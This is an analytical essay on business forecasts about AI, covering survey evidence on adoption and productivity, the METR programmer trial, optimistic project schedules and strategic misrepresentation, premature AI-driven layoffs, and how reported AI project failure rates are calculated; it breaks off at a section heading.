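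Executives and employees may not have the same tools. Section's *85% of Enterprise Employees Aren’t Using AI to Drive Business Value* found that non-managers were 48% less likely than top executives to have access to AI tools and 54% less likely to receive training. In the June edition, executives were more than twice as likely to say their company had given them tools that can run agents. Some of the difference in hours may therefore come from executives having better software. An executive who doesn't know this could draw the wrong conclusion about her staff, but giving them the same tools might produce some of the gains she expects.

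Executives also answer for the whole firm and see changes that employees don't. Zillman reports that the economist Nicholas Bloom, who co-authored the four-country survey, gave two possible reasons why executives expect more from AI than employees do. Either employees know best and their bosses have believed the hype, or "Employees probably don't see the full picture." Bloom leans towards the second. He described an executive who listened to his staff discuss how AI could make their work more efficient while he was wondering whether to reshape their entire division. Bloom was talking about expectations, but the same applies to present benefits. If a company has automated half of its invoice processing, the finance chief knows how much that saved, while a designer may have noticed no change.

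On the other hand, employees can see drawbacks that executives miss. Solis cites research by Workday, a maker of personnel and finance software, which estimated that about four of every ten hours gained from AI are spent correcting and reworking its output. The person who saves time may not be the one who makes the corrections. Suppose an executive saves three hours by having AI write a project plan, and four members of her team then spend an hour each working out which parts are wrong. She could accurately report saving three hours, even though the company lost an hour overall.

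Executives and employees may also have reasons to skew their answers. An executive who approved the AI budget would like it to have worked, and an employee may prefer not to reveal that they have free time. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer now expects more from them, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Anonymous surveys make it less risky for employees to admit that AI saves them time, but they may still understate the savings out of habit.

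Finally, the executives and workers in these surveys mostly work at different companies. Asana sampled its two groups independently, so its executives may come from companies that use AI better than the workers' companies do. For a more direct test, researchers could ask each executive how many hours a week AI saves the average non-manager in her own company, ask those employees the same about themselves, and check a sample of the answers against timed tasks. An executive who saves eight hours herself and correctly says her staff save one isn't overestimating. If she says six, she is probably generalising from her own experience, the error Levie described.

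## How accurate business forecasts about AI have been

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. It runs the survey every two weeks, and about 20,000 businesses reply each time. Anyone can compare the expectations from one round with the AI use that businesses report six months later.

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, published in July 2026, Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared businesses' expected and actual adoption of AI. They found that businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and most recently at close to the expected rate.

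### Forecasts of AI use

The earliest forecasts were too high. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% over six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a report on the paper by TechInformed, a technology news site. The Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) shows an even larger expected rise that autumn, when 3.8% of businesses used AI and 6.5% planned to within six months. Use was still about 5.7% in September 2024.

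The error in the middle phase was probably small, because other researchers using the same survey found the forecasts from around that time roughly right. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), finds that about 9% of businesses planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use had matched this by the end of June. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that businesses' expectations began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still growing at its old pace. Use sped up about six months later, as businesses had expected.

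TechInformed reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% reported using it.

Newer forecasts can also be scored against figures published since then. The forecasts in the table below come from Allen's note, two Census working papers (*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*), and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The 2026 results come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the AI consultancy Kent Applied tabulates each Census round.

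| Date of forecast | Expected share using AI six months or so later | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.6% | about 5.7% |
| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | about 21% |
| Early April 2026 | 23% at most | 24.6% |

The last row suggests that businesses have recently begun to underestimate their future use of AI. Their forecasts are still more useful than assuming that nothing will change. In December 2025, 18% of businesses used AI and 21% expected to be using it within six months. About 21% were using it in June 2026, so assuming no change would have given a figure three points too low.

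No one can score businesses' forecasts from the summer and early autumn of 2025 in this way, because the Census Bureau changed its question that November, before those forecasts fell due. It had asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it began asking about AI used "in any of its business functions". A restaurant that used AI only to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November. Goldschlag puts the share of businesses using AI at 10% under the old question in September and 17.3% under the new one in November. Someone who missed the change might conclude that adoption had far exceeded the forecasts.

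Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the survey's wording changed again because of an executive order. Since October 19, 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new name seems to have had little effect on reported use, which was 24.6% in the last round with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

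The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that businesses predicted their AI use to within 2 percentage points on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. A 2-point error is small when a fifth of businesses use AI, but it equals half the total in 2023, when about 4% did. Finance and professional services, which already used AI more than most industries, still underestimated its growth in late 2025.

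National forecasts can also be accurate when many firms' own forecasts are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 firms expect to be using AI in six months. Six of them don't, but seven of the other 80 do, so 21 firms end up using it. The overall forecast is off by only one point, although 13 firms were wrong about themselves. The Census comparison shows that firms' errors roughly cancel out, which is useful for forecasting the economy but less useful to a board judging a single forecast.

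The definition of using AI is also easy to meet. A firm counts as a user if it used AI for any business function in the past two weeks, so the retailer with the customer service agent would have counted from the first day of its pilot. Companies can buy a subscription in an afternoon. It is therefore unsurprising that they predict their own use fairly well, or that they have sometimes adopted generative AI faster than they forecast, as S&P Global found.

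### Forecasts of production

Companies have made more ambitious forecasts about how soon their pilots will become working systems. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025, all of them directly involved in their company's AI work. A quarter said their company had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months.

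For the forecast to come true, another 29% of the organisations would have had to cross the 40% threshold within six months, when only 25% had crossed it before then. Deloitte treats the forecast as evidence that "the pathway to value is clear and achievable", but it shows only what respondents hoped or expected. In the same report, Deloitte warns that a use case estimated to take three months can take 18 once the company tries to connect it to its other systems. Deloitte doesn't say how often this happens, and it sells help with such projects.

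The six months ended in March 2026. To check the forecast, Deloitte would need to survey the same organisations again, and the result could still be misleading, because the share in production depends on how many experiments a company has. Suppose a company has 6 of its 20 experiments in production, or 30%. If over six months it puts four more into production, as planned, and starts ten new ones, it will have 10 of 30 in production, or 33%, and miss the target. If it instead puts none into production and cancels five failing pilots, it will have 6 of 15, or 40%, and hit the target. It would be better to forecast which specific experiments will be in production, and by what date.

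In Deloitte's survey, 36% of companies also expected to have fully automated at least 10% of their jobs within a year, a period that ended in September 2026. In another survey a few months later, only 8% of executives thought AI would reduce their workforce by more than 5% over the next three years. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, since a company can automate a job and move the person who did it to another. Deloitte's respondents may also be more optimistic than executives in general, because they all work on AI projects.

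### Forecasts of productivity

In that second survey, *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues questioned nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries and a university ran the one in Australia. Most of the respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, though 28% did not use it at all.

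In the survey, 89% of respondents said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the past three years. The average gain was 0.29%. For the next three years, they expected an average gain of 1.4%, nearly five times as much, and a 0.7% fall in employment.

The researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 American workers. The workers expected a smaller rise in productivity than executives did, and thought AI would add jobs at their firms.

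| Expected effect of AI over the next three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| American executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| British executives | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| American employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Executives' forecasts varied more than the averages suggest. Sixty per cent expected AI to have no effect on productivity over the next three years, 25% expected a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expected a larger gain. Yotzov and colleagues counted a gain above 5% as 7.5%, so this last group accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4% average forecast (0.12 × 7.5). Only a minority of executives therefore believe that AI is about to transform their business, even if theirs is the view reported in the news.

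It is too early to say whether the 1.4% forecast is too high. It is reasonable to expect a larger gain in the next three years than in the last three, because the earlier period began around the launch of ChatGPT, when few firms had a use for language models. The forecast amounts to less than half a percentage point a year, and economists' estimates differ by far more than that. Yotzov and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity for a decade, and Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% in total over ten years to a related measure, total factor productivity.

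*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI has so far had a small effect on American productivity growth, using evidence mostly up to June 2026. This agrees with what executives say about the past, but does not show whether their forecasts will be accurate.

British executives have become more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. Between February and April 2025 they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.9%. They also came to expect a larger fall in employment, 1.4% rather than 0.8%. Over the same period their own use of AI rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Perhaps trying the tools made them too hopeful, as Levie's account would suggest, or perhaps they noticed that the tools had improved. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and the first forecasts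 can't be checked until 2028.

The size of these forecasts also depends heavily on the question. American executives in this survey expected a gain of 2.3% over three years, while finance chiefs surveyed at about the same time by Baslandze and colleagues expected 3.0% in 2026 alone. The finance chiefs were asked about output per worker, and the gains they perceived were larger than those implied by their answers about revenue and employment. A board told that its peers expect AI to raise productivity by 3% should find out what those peers were asked.

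Highfill and Samuels provide some evidence about an older generation of AI. They compared the reasons businesses gave for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where a larger share of adopters wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Labour's contribution to output growth showed no statistically significant relative decline in industries where a larger share wanted to automate tasks. AI users were then a small minority in their industries, so a company could have achieved its aim without visibly changing the industry-wide figures.

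### Forecasts that are too extreme

Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives' AI forecasts deserve some confidence because the same panels have forecast their own sales well. Each quarter, American and British executives predict their firm's sales growth over the coming year, and a year later the researchers compare the predictions with actual growth. In one set of 35,857 forecasts, each additional percentage point of predicted growth was associated with about 0.49 points more actual growth. For employment, the figure was 0.47.

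The paper describes these forecasts as accurate. They are informative, since firms that expect to grow faster than others usually do, but they differ from one another about twice as much as they should. Each extra point of forecast growth went with only about 0.49 points of actual growth, when it would have gone with one full point if executives' forecasts were right on average at every level.

This suggests a simple correction, which moves each forecast about halfway towards the average:

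corrected forecast = average outcome + 0.49 × (firm's forecast − average forecast)

Suppose the average firm forecasts growth of 5% and the average outcome is also 5%. If one firm forecasts 20%, the correction keeps 0.49 of the 15-point gap from the average, or about 7 points, and gives a forecast of about 12%. The firm will probably still grow much faster than most, but by less than it expects. A firm that forecasts a 10% fall in sales gets a corrected forecast of about −2%, because it was too pessimistic.

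The forecasts in this example are too extreme, but they aren't too high on average. A group of forecasters can have either fault or both. If the average forecast were 8% and the average outcome still 5%, the group would also be too optimistic by three percentage points, and the corrections would change as follows.

| Firm's forecast | Corrected, if the average forecast is 5% | Corrected, if the average forecast is 8% |
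|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| −10% | −2.4% | −3.8% |

In the second case, a company that subtracted three points from every forecast to correct for optimism would fix the average. But forecasts for its most optimistic divisions would still be too high, and those for its most pessimistic divisions would become even more pessimistic.

Data errors, such as typing 20 instead of 2 or leaving out a subsidiary, may partly explain the figure of 0.49, so it doesn't prove that executives misjudge their prospects. If such errors made up half of the variation in the recorded forecasts, the figure would be about 0.5 even if every executive's real expectation were perfectly calibrated. Unexpected events can't explain it, because they scatter results above and below the forecasts without making high forecasts too high and low ones too low. For someone who has only the survey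 answers, the correction is the same whatever the cause. But a finance chief who has checked her figures carefully has less reason to halve the distance between her forecast and everyone else's.

Nobody has yet estimated this number for AI forecasts. If it were also 0.49, and the average expected productivity gain of 1.4% turned out to be right, a firm expecting 7.5% should plan for about 4.4%, and firms expecting no gain should plan for about 0.7%. The correction would leave the average at 1.4%, so only actual results can show whether executives as a group expect too much.

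Skill at forecasting sales may not carry over to AI either, because company accounts don't show executives what AI contributed.

### The METR trial

People can misjudge AI's effect on their work even after the work is done. Lobentanzer (2026) reviewed controlled trials of AI tools and found systematic gaps between what people expected and what happened. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the best-known of these trials, which included a forecast, a later estimate and a measurement of the same thing.

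METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work through 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI.

The programmers' forecast could be an honest mistake about new tools. Their belief afterward is more troubling for anyone who relies on surveys, because they had just done the work and still misjudged whether the tools had sped them up or slowed them down. An executive who reports that AI saves her eight hours a week has usually had less opportunity to compare working with and without it. However, the trial was small and covered only experts working on code they already knew well, where an AI assistant has the least to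 add.

The result is also out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the tasks where it helped most.

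The programmers' prediction of 24% was badly wrong in early 2025, but within a year or so it may have been about right, or too low. A forecast of what AI will be able to do can be wrong mainly about the date. That error still matters to a company that has already cut staff because of the forecast. But a company that took the first trial as proof that AI doesn't help programmers would also have been wrong.

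### Which forecasts missed

These forecasts don't show that businesses generally expect too much of AI. Businesses overestimated how many of them would use it in 2023, but their forecasts have since been close, and lately a little low. The METR programmers overestimated how much AI would speed them up, yet most executives expect no productivity gain over the next three years, and the average gain they forecast is modest. The forecast in Deloitte's survey about moving pilots into production looks most like the retailer's six-month promise. It required much faster progress than companies had made before, which is a reason to suspect it was too optimistic, though the survey alone can't show that.

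## Why companies keep optimistic schedules

Suppose the engineer who has to connect the retailer's agent to the billing system thinks the rollout will take fourteen months, but the board still hears six. The planning fallacy can explain why the chief operating officer believes in six months, but it can't fully explain why the engineer's better estimate never reaches the people who approve the budget.

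### Honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, give two explanations for forecasts that keep turning out too hopeful. In the delusion model, planners believe their own dates. In the deception model, they know or suspect that the dates are wrong, and they understate time and cost so that their project wins approval. The usual name for this is strategic misrepresentation. (Managers themselves tend to blame bad luck, but luck alone should make some projects early.)

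Deception is more likely when one person relies on another's knowledge to make a decision and the two want different things. A board wants a working AI agent, but the officer may want a bigger department, and may have left for another job before anyone can check whether the deployment date was met.

Deliberate understatement and honest misjudgement can occur in the same project. The Sydney Opera House had a published budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, nearly fifteen times as much. The architect's son told Flyvbjerg that politicians had published about an eighth of the real budget to get the building approved. If he is right, politics accounts for a factor of eight, while honest misjudgement and other causes account for a little under two. He was defending his father, so this split is only a rough guide.

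Flyvbjerg and his co-authors expect delusion where forecasters get little feedback, and deception where they gain from a forecast that looks good.

| | Forecasters gain from accuracy | Forecasters gain from a hopeful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, clear feedback | Weather forecasts: little of either | Release dates of video games: deception |
| Little feedback | Start-ups run by their owners: delusion | First-of-a-kind chemical plants: both |

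Most AI deployments probably belong with the chemical plants, since few companies have done many of them and the sponsors usually compete for money.

The best evidence that incentives matter comes from comparing railways with roads. In the United States, cities compete for rail grants from a limited federal budget, while most road money comes as a block. On average, rail projects overrun their costs by about twice as much as road projects. Rail passenger forecasts are also far too high, whereas road traffic forecasts show no such bias. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of error in 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. But planners also build fewer railways than roads, which gives them less chance to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incentives.

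Several kinds of evidence could distinguish honest optimism from deliberately short estimates in an AI programme. Someone independent could survey the engineers anonymously about when they expect the agent to be in production. If they say fourteen months and the board paper gives six, somebody shortened the estimate on the way up. If they also say six, the optimism is probably honest. The company could also tie part of the sponsor's bonus to the accuracy of the date. If the forecast jumps from six months to twelve the next day, with no new information about the project, the sponsor probably already knew that six months was too short. Honest forecasters should also improve by their tenth agent, while people who gain from short estimates have no reason to.

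The size of the error is a poorer guide to motive. In *Double Whammy*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) tried to infer motives from the cost overruns of 1,471 IT projects worth $241 billion. The distribution of overruns changed shape at two points, and they attributed overruns below the lower point to politics and those above the upper point to managers who ignore rare disasters. They may be right, but overruns don't directly show what anyone believed when they wrote the budget.

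### Finance chiefs' 80% ranges

A forecaster can be honest and right on average, yet still give the board far too narrow a range. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey ran 40 quarterly surveys of American finance executives between June 2001 and March 2011. They asked for three figures for the S&P 500's return over the next year: the expected return, a low figure that the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

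The low and high figures mark an 80% range, so a well-calibrated group's ranges would contain the actual return about 80% of the time. These executives' ranges contained it in 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts. Their ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns since 1950 had spanned 42.2 points.

Returns fell below the range nearly as often as above it, 30.5% of the time compared with 33.2%. The executives were too sure of their forecasts, which Moore and Healy call overprecision, but they weren't especially optimistic. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual executives through 14,800 such forecasts and found the same combination. Executives widened their ranges after a miss, but they remained far too narrow.

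Nobody in these surveys forecast an AI project, and usually only 5% to 8% of the executives invited replied. Share prices are hard to predict, and finance chiefs might know their own projects better, so in 2007 Ben-David and colleagues asked for the same three figures about the return on the firm's own investments. The answers implied a typical variation of 5.3 percentage points, against 36.5 for the returns that public companies had earned on their capital. The researchers couldn't see how the projects turned out, and company-wide returns are an imperfect comparison. But executives who gave narrow ranges for the market tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects too.

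The study gives a board a reason to distrust "five to seven months", but no reason to think that six is too early. But a six-month project can easily finish a year late and can't finish more than six months early, so a narrow range for a deadline probably leaves out more delays than early finishes, even if six months is the most likely result.

### Investors, rivals and vendors

An executive may also keep an optimistic date because it appeals to stakeholders. People Managing People cites a December 2025 poll by Resume.org in which 59% of hiring managers said they emphasise AI when announcing layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to money problems. The poll comes from a careers website and concerns layoffs, not schedules, but these respondents admitted choosing the AI explanation for its audience. That explanation doesn't seem to predict better results. Angelo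 (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, in which 80% reported workforce reductions, but the reductions were not correlated with higher returns.

Fear of rivals has a similar effect. HFS Research, working with the IT services company Wipro, surveyed 101 top executives at large companies and concluded that fear of missing out leads them to report AI progress without proof. A company can also announce a date to hold off competitors. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors describe games companies that repeatedly announce release dates they don't keep, to stop customers from buying a rival's game. A retailer that announces its AI agent for the spring may have similar motives, and its board may then treat the announcement as a forecast.

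Vendors have the most obvious incentive. A supplier that can charge extra for later changes can profit by bidding low to win the contract and recovering the money afterwards, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the "winner's blessing". Consultants have a similar but weaker incentive. One manager told Flyvbjerg's researchers that many consultants have reason "to try to prolong the life of projects" that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

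A retailer can test a vendor's six-month claim by offering to pay only when the agent reaches a stated level of production use. A refusal suggests that the vendor has considered how the project could run late, but it doesn't prove that the vendor is bluffing, because the retailer's own disorganised contracts might cause the delay.

### When the shortest estimate wins

Budget contests can produce dates that are too early even if nobody is deluded or dishonest. Suppose several teams offer to build the retailer's agent, and the job will take 12 months whichever team does it. Each team's estimate is equally likely to be 9, 12 or 15 months, so the estimates are right on average. The board picks the team with the shortest estimate.

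With five teams, the chance that at least one estimates nine months is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%. The average winning estimate is 9.4 months, but the project takes 12.

| Number of teams | Average winning estimate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | none |
| 2 | 10.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 3 | 10.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 5 | 9.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 10 | 9.1 months | 2.9 months |

More competition makes the promised date less accurate. The board would do better to average all the estimates, which gives 12 months in the long run.

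Real proposals also differ in how long the work will take, so choosing the shortest estimate can make sense. Suppose the true durations of five projects average 12 months, and that both the durations and the errors in the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three months. On average, the shortest estimate will be 7.1 months, and that project will take 9.5. The board gets a faster project than average, but it arrives about two and a half months later than promised. Moving the winning estimate halfway back to the average, as with the sales forecasts, would have corrected the estimate.

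A long run of late projects therefore doesn't prove delusion or deception. A company that wants to know the cause should keep the estimates it rejected. If all the teams' estimates were about right on average, the error came from how the company chose among them.

Promotion may select people in the same way. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and end up either at the top or fired, while the rest stay in the middle ranks.

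### Bad news on its way up

After approval, the people doing the work usually find out about delays first, and telling their superiors can be unpleasant. A British transport planner told Flyvbjerg's researchers that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell the politicians, who know a higher figure would reduce the chance of national funding.

Slight reluctance to pass on bad news adds up when several people have to relay it. If a warning must go through four people, and each independently passes it on 70% of the time, the board hears it 24% of the time (0.7^4). None of them has to lie, because a statement like "Some risks remain around billing" can be true and still leave out an eight-month delay.

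### Job cuts before the AI was ready

An optimistic schedule does the most damage when a company acts on it early. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, surveyed 1,006 executives about AI-related headcount cuts. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that 39% of them had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI and 21% had made large ones. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

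The survey report, as quoted in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, concludes that anticipatory cuts are thirty times as common as cuts from real use. But that figure compares anticipatory cuts of every size (60%) with only the large cuts from real use (2%). Large anticipatory cuts (21%) are about ten times as common as large cuts from real use. Even that 21% is hard to reconcile with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which few executives expected AI to shrink their workforce substantially.

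McKinsey found that AI-related job reductions over the past year fell well short of what respondents to its previous survey had expected. Yet a larger share of respondents now expects reductions in the coming year than did in 2025. Better models might justify this increase, but it could also occur if executives had postponed their predictions by a year without asking why the earlier ones were wrong.

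Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a company reversing course on replacing staff with AI. According to Gizmodo, it froze hiring in 2023, and by 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was boasting that AI had helped shrink the workforce from 3,800 to 2,000 through what he called "natural attrition", not layoffs. He said chatbots handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within a month of their launch and did the work of 700 people. TechSpot reports that in May 2025 he told Bloomberg the result had been "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

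*Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that he denied this was a reversal on AI. He is partly right, because the chatbot did launch and took on most of the conversations. Klarna seems to have overestimated how good the service would be, not how soon the system would work.

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia launched a voice bot that asks callers what they need and routes them to a specialist. In late July it confirmed that it was cutting 45 jobs (Reuters, 2025). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones (Finance Sector Union, *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*). The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts.

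The bank apologised and told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The workers could keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy. The union accused the bank of using AI as cover for cutting costs, so the two sides disagree about whether this was delusion or deception. Knowing what the call records from June and July showed, and who had read them before the announcement, would largely settle the question.

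Many accounts also include Ford, which has hired veteran engineers to improve quality control. Charles Poon, a vice president, said that "mistakenly, we thought" introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. But Ford's statement in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) describes more than 350 specialists whom it promoted or newly hired, and *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) says this took three years. Ford is therefore a doubtful example of a company undoing AI layoffs, though Poon's remark is a good example of an executive admitting that he expected too much of AI.

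Bussewitz (2026) acknowledges in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* that nobody knows how often companies reverse AI-related job cuts. Companies have reason to rehire quietly. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less* (Stan, 2026) cites Forrester's figure that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. The figure appears to come from a survey published in April 2025, so it probably predates well over a year of progress in AI. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* (Hoque) describes the survey as finding that 55% of businesses with AI layoffs had made wrong decisions about staffing, which could include dismissing the wrong people.

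### Ambitious targets

Companies sometimes set a date as a bet, so missing it doesn't always mean that they forecast badly. Suppose a retailer can spend $1 million on an attempt to have an AI agent working by Christmas. The attempt has a 30% chance of success, and it brings in $5 million if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. The expected gain is 0.3 × $5 million − $1 million, or $0.5 million, so the retailer should try even though it will probably miss the date.

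The calculation changes if the retailer dismisses its customer service staff in October. The agent is as likely to work as before, but if a failure costs another $2 million in rehiring and lost customers, the expected result is a loss of $0.9 million (0.5 − 0.7 × 2).

Moving slowly also has disadvantages. Nine months after Commonwealth Bank withdrew its cuts, its chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote in *The AI future Australia chooses to build* (2026) that the bigger mistake would be "to let caution become delay". Tom DeMarco, a software writer whom Budzier and Flyvbjerg quote, argued that finishing on time should never have been the supreme goal of software projects, because transforming a company matters more.

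A tight deadline may also speed up the work. Buehler's students typically finished assignments about a day before they were due, so they might well have finished earlier if the deadline had been earlier. But the target can also bias the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced estate agents valued a house after inspecting it and reading about recent sales nearby. The researchers had randomly raised or lowered the listing price by up to 11%, and the agents' valuations rose and fell with it, although the agents insisted that it had made no difference. An engineer who has heard "six months" from the chief executive may be just as unaware of its effect on her own estimate, so it is better to ask for her estimate before announcing the target.

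Executives can also relabel a date as a stretch target after they miss it. A board can check whether it was one by looking for a separate forecast made when the date was set, with a probability attached, and by finding out which of the two dates the staffing budget used.

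## What published AI project failure rates measure

A board that doubts the chief operating officer's six-month timeline might look up how often AI projects fail. It would find figures of 42%, 80% and 95%, which come from different ways of counting. An invented example shows how much such figures can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### One portfolio, three failure rates

Suppose a group of companies starts 100 AI pilots in January. By December they have cancelled 40, another 30 are still running as pilots, and 30 are in production. Finance departments have confirmed a profit from five of the systems in production.

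| Meaning of failure | Pilots that count as failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 40 | 40% |
| Not in production | 40 cancelled, 30 still in pilot | 70% |
| No measured profit | The same 70, plus 25 in production | 95% |

The 95% includes 25 systems that people use every day. Perhaps ten of them save staff time that nobody has measured in money, eight launched too recently to judge, and seven lose money.

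The rates also depend on the date of the count. If the companies spend the following year cancelling 18 of the 30 unfinished pilots and launching the other 12, the cancelled share rises from 40% to 58%, while the share not in production falls from 70% to 58%.

Counting companies instead of pilots also changes the failure rate. Suppose 20 companies each ran five pilots, and five of the 100 pilots were profitable. If those five were at different companies, 75% of companies had no profitable pilot. If all five were at one company, 95% had none.

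### Where the 80% and the 95% come from

*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, by the American research institute RAND, repeats other people's estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail. Articles often credit RAND with finding that figure, but its researchers interviewed data scientists and engineers to learn why projects fail. Interviews like these can reveal, as RAND's did, that leaders underestimate the time and cost of preparing data, but they can't show what share of all projects failed. RAND also advises leaders to commit each product team to one problem for at least a year, twice as long as the retailer's whole schedule.

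A similar figure, 85%, has a clearer history. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces it to a 2018 prediction by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Writers turned this into a claim that 85% of projects fail, but a project can produce errors and still succeed. A fraud detector that wrongly flags some customers may still save a bank a lot of money. The prediction's date has passed, but its wording is too vague to check whether it was right. The similarity between this figure and RAND's 80% doesn't prove a connection. RAND's figure comes without a sample, a definition of failure or a time limit.

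The 95% failure rate comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025). According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*, the researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. They found that 60% of organisations had evaluated custom or task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into production.

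The report describes the other 95% in different places as organisations that got no return, pilots that had no measurable effect on profit, and tools that never reached production. None of these descriptions fits, because 80% of the organisations never ran a pilot. Of every 20 that did, 5 succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots was 75%, as the podcast host Wiblin (2026) pointed out.

Even the 75% is very uncertain. Wiblin and the software engineer Goedecke (2025, *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*) both think the percentages probably come from the 52 interviews alone. If they are right, about ten organisations ran pilots and two or three succeeded. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%.

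To count as a success, a tool had to have an effect on productivity or profit that users or executives described as "marked and sustained". Wiblin says it had to have this effect within six months. According to the report, large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so if the six months began with the pilot, a typical successful rollout at a large company would have counted as a failure. The report also gives deployment rates of about 67% for tools that organisations developed with outside partners and 33% for tools they built themselves. The combined rate would be at least 33%, so these figures must use a looser standard of success than the 5% figure or cover a different set of pilots.

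NANDA, the report's sponsor, has an interest in the result. It designs protocols for an internet of AI agents, according to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025). The report attributes most failures to tools that don't learn or remember, and recommends agent frameworks, including NANDA's own, as the remedy. It reports better results for general chatbots, with about 83% of pilots leading to implementation.

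### Counts of abandoned projects

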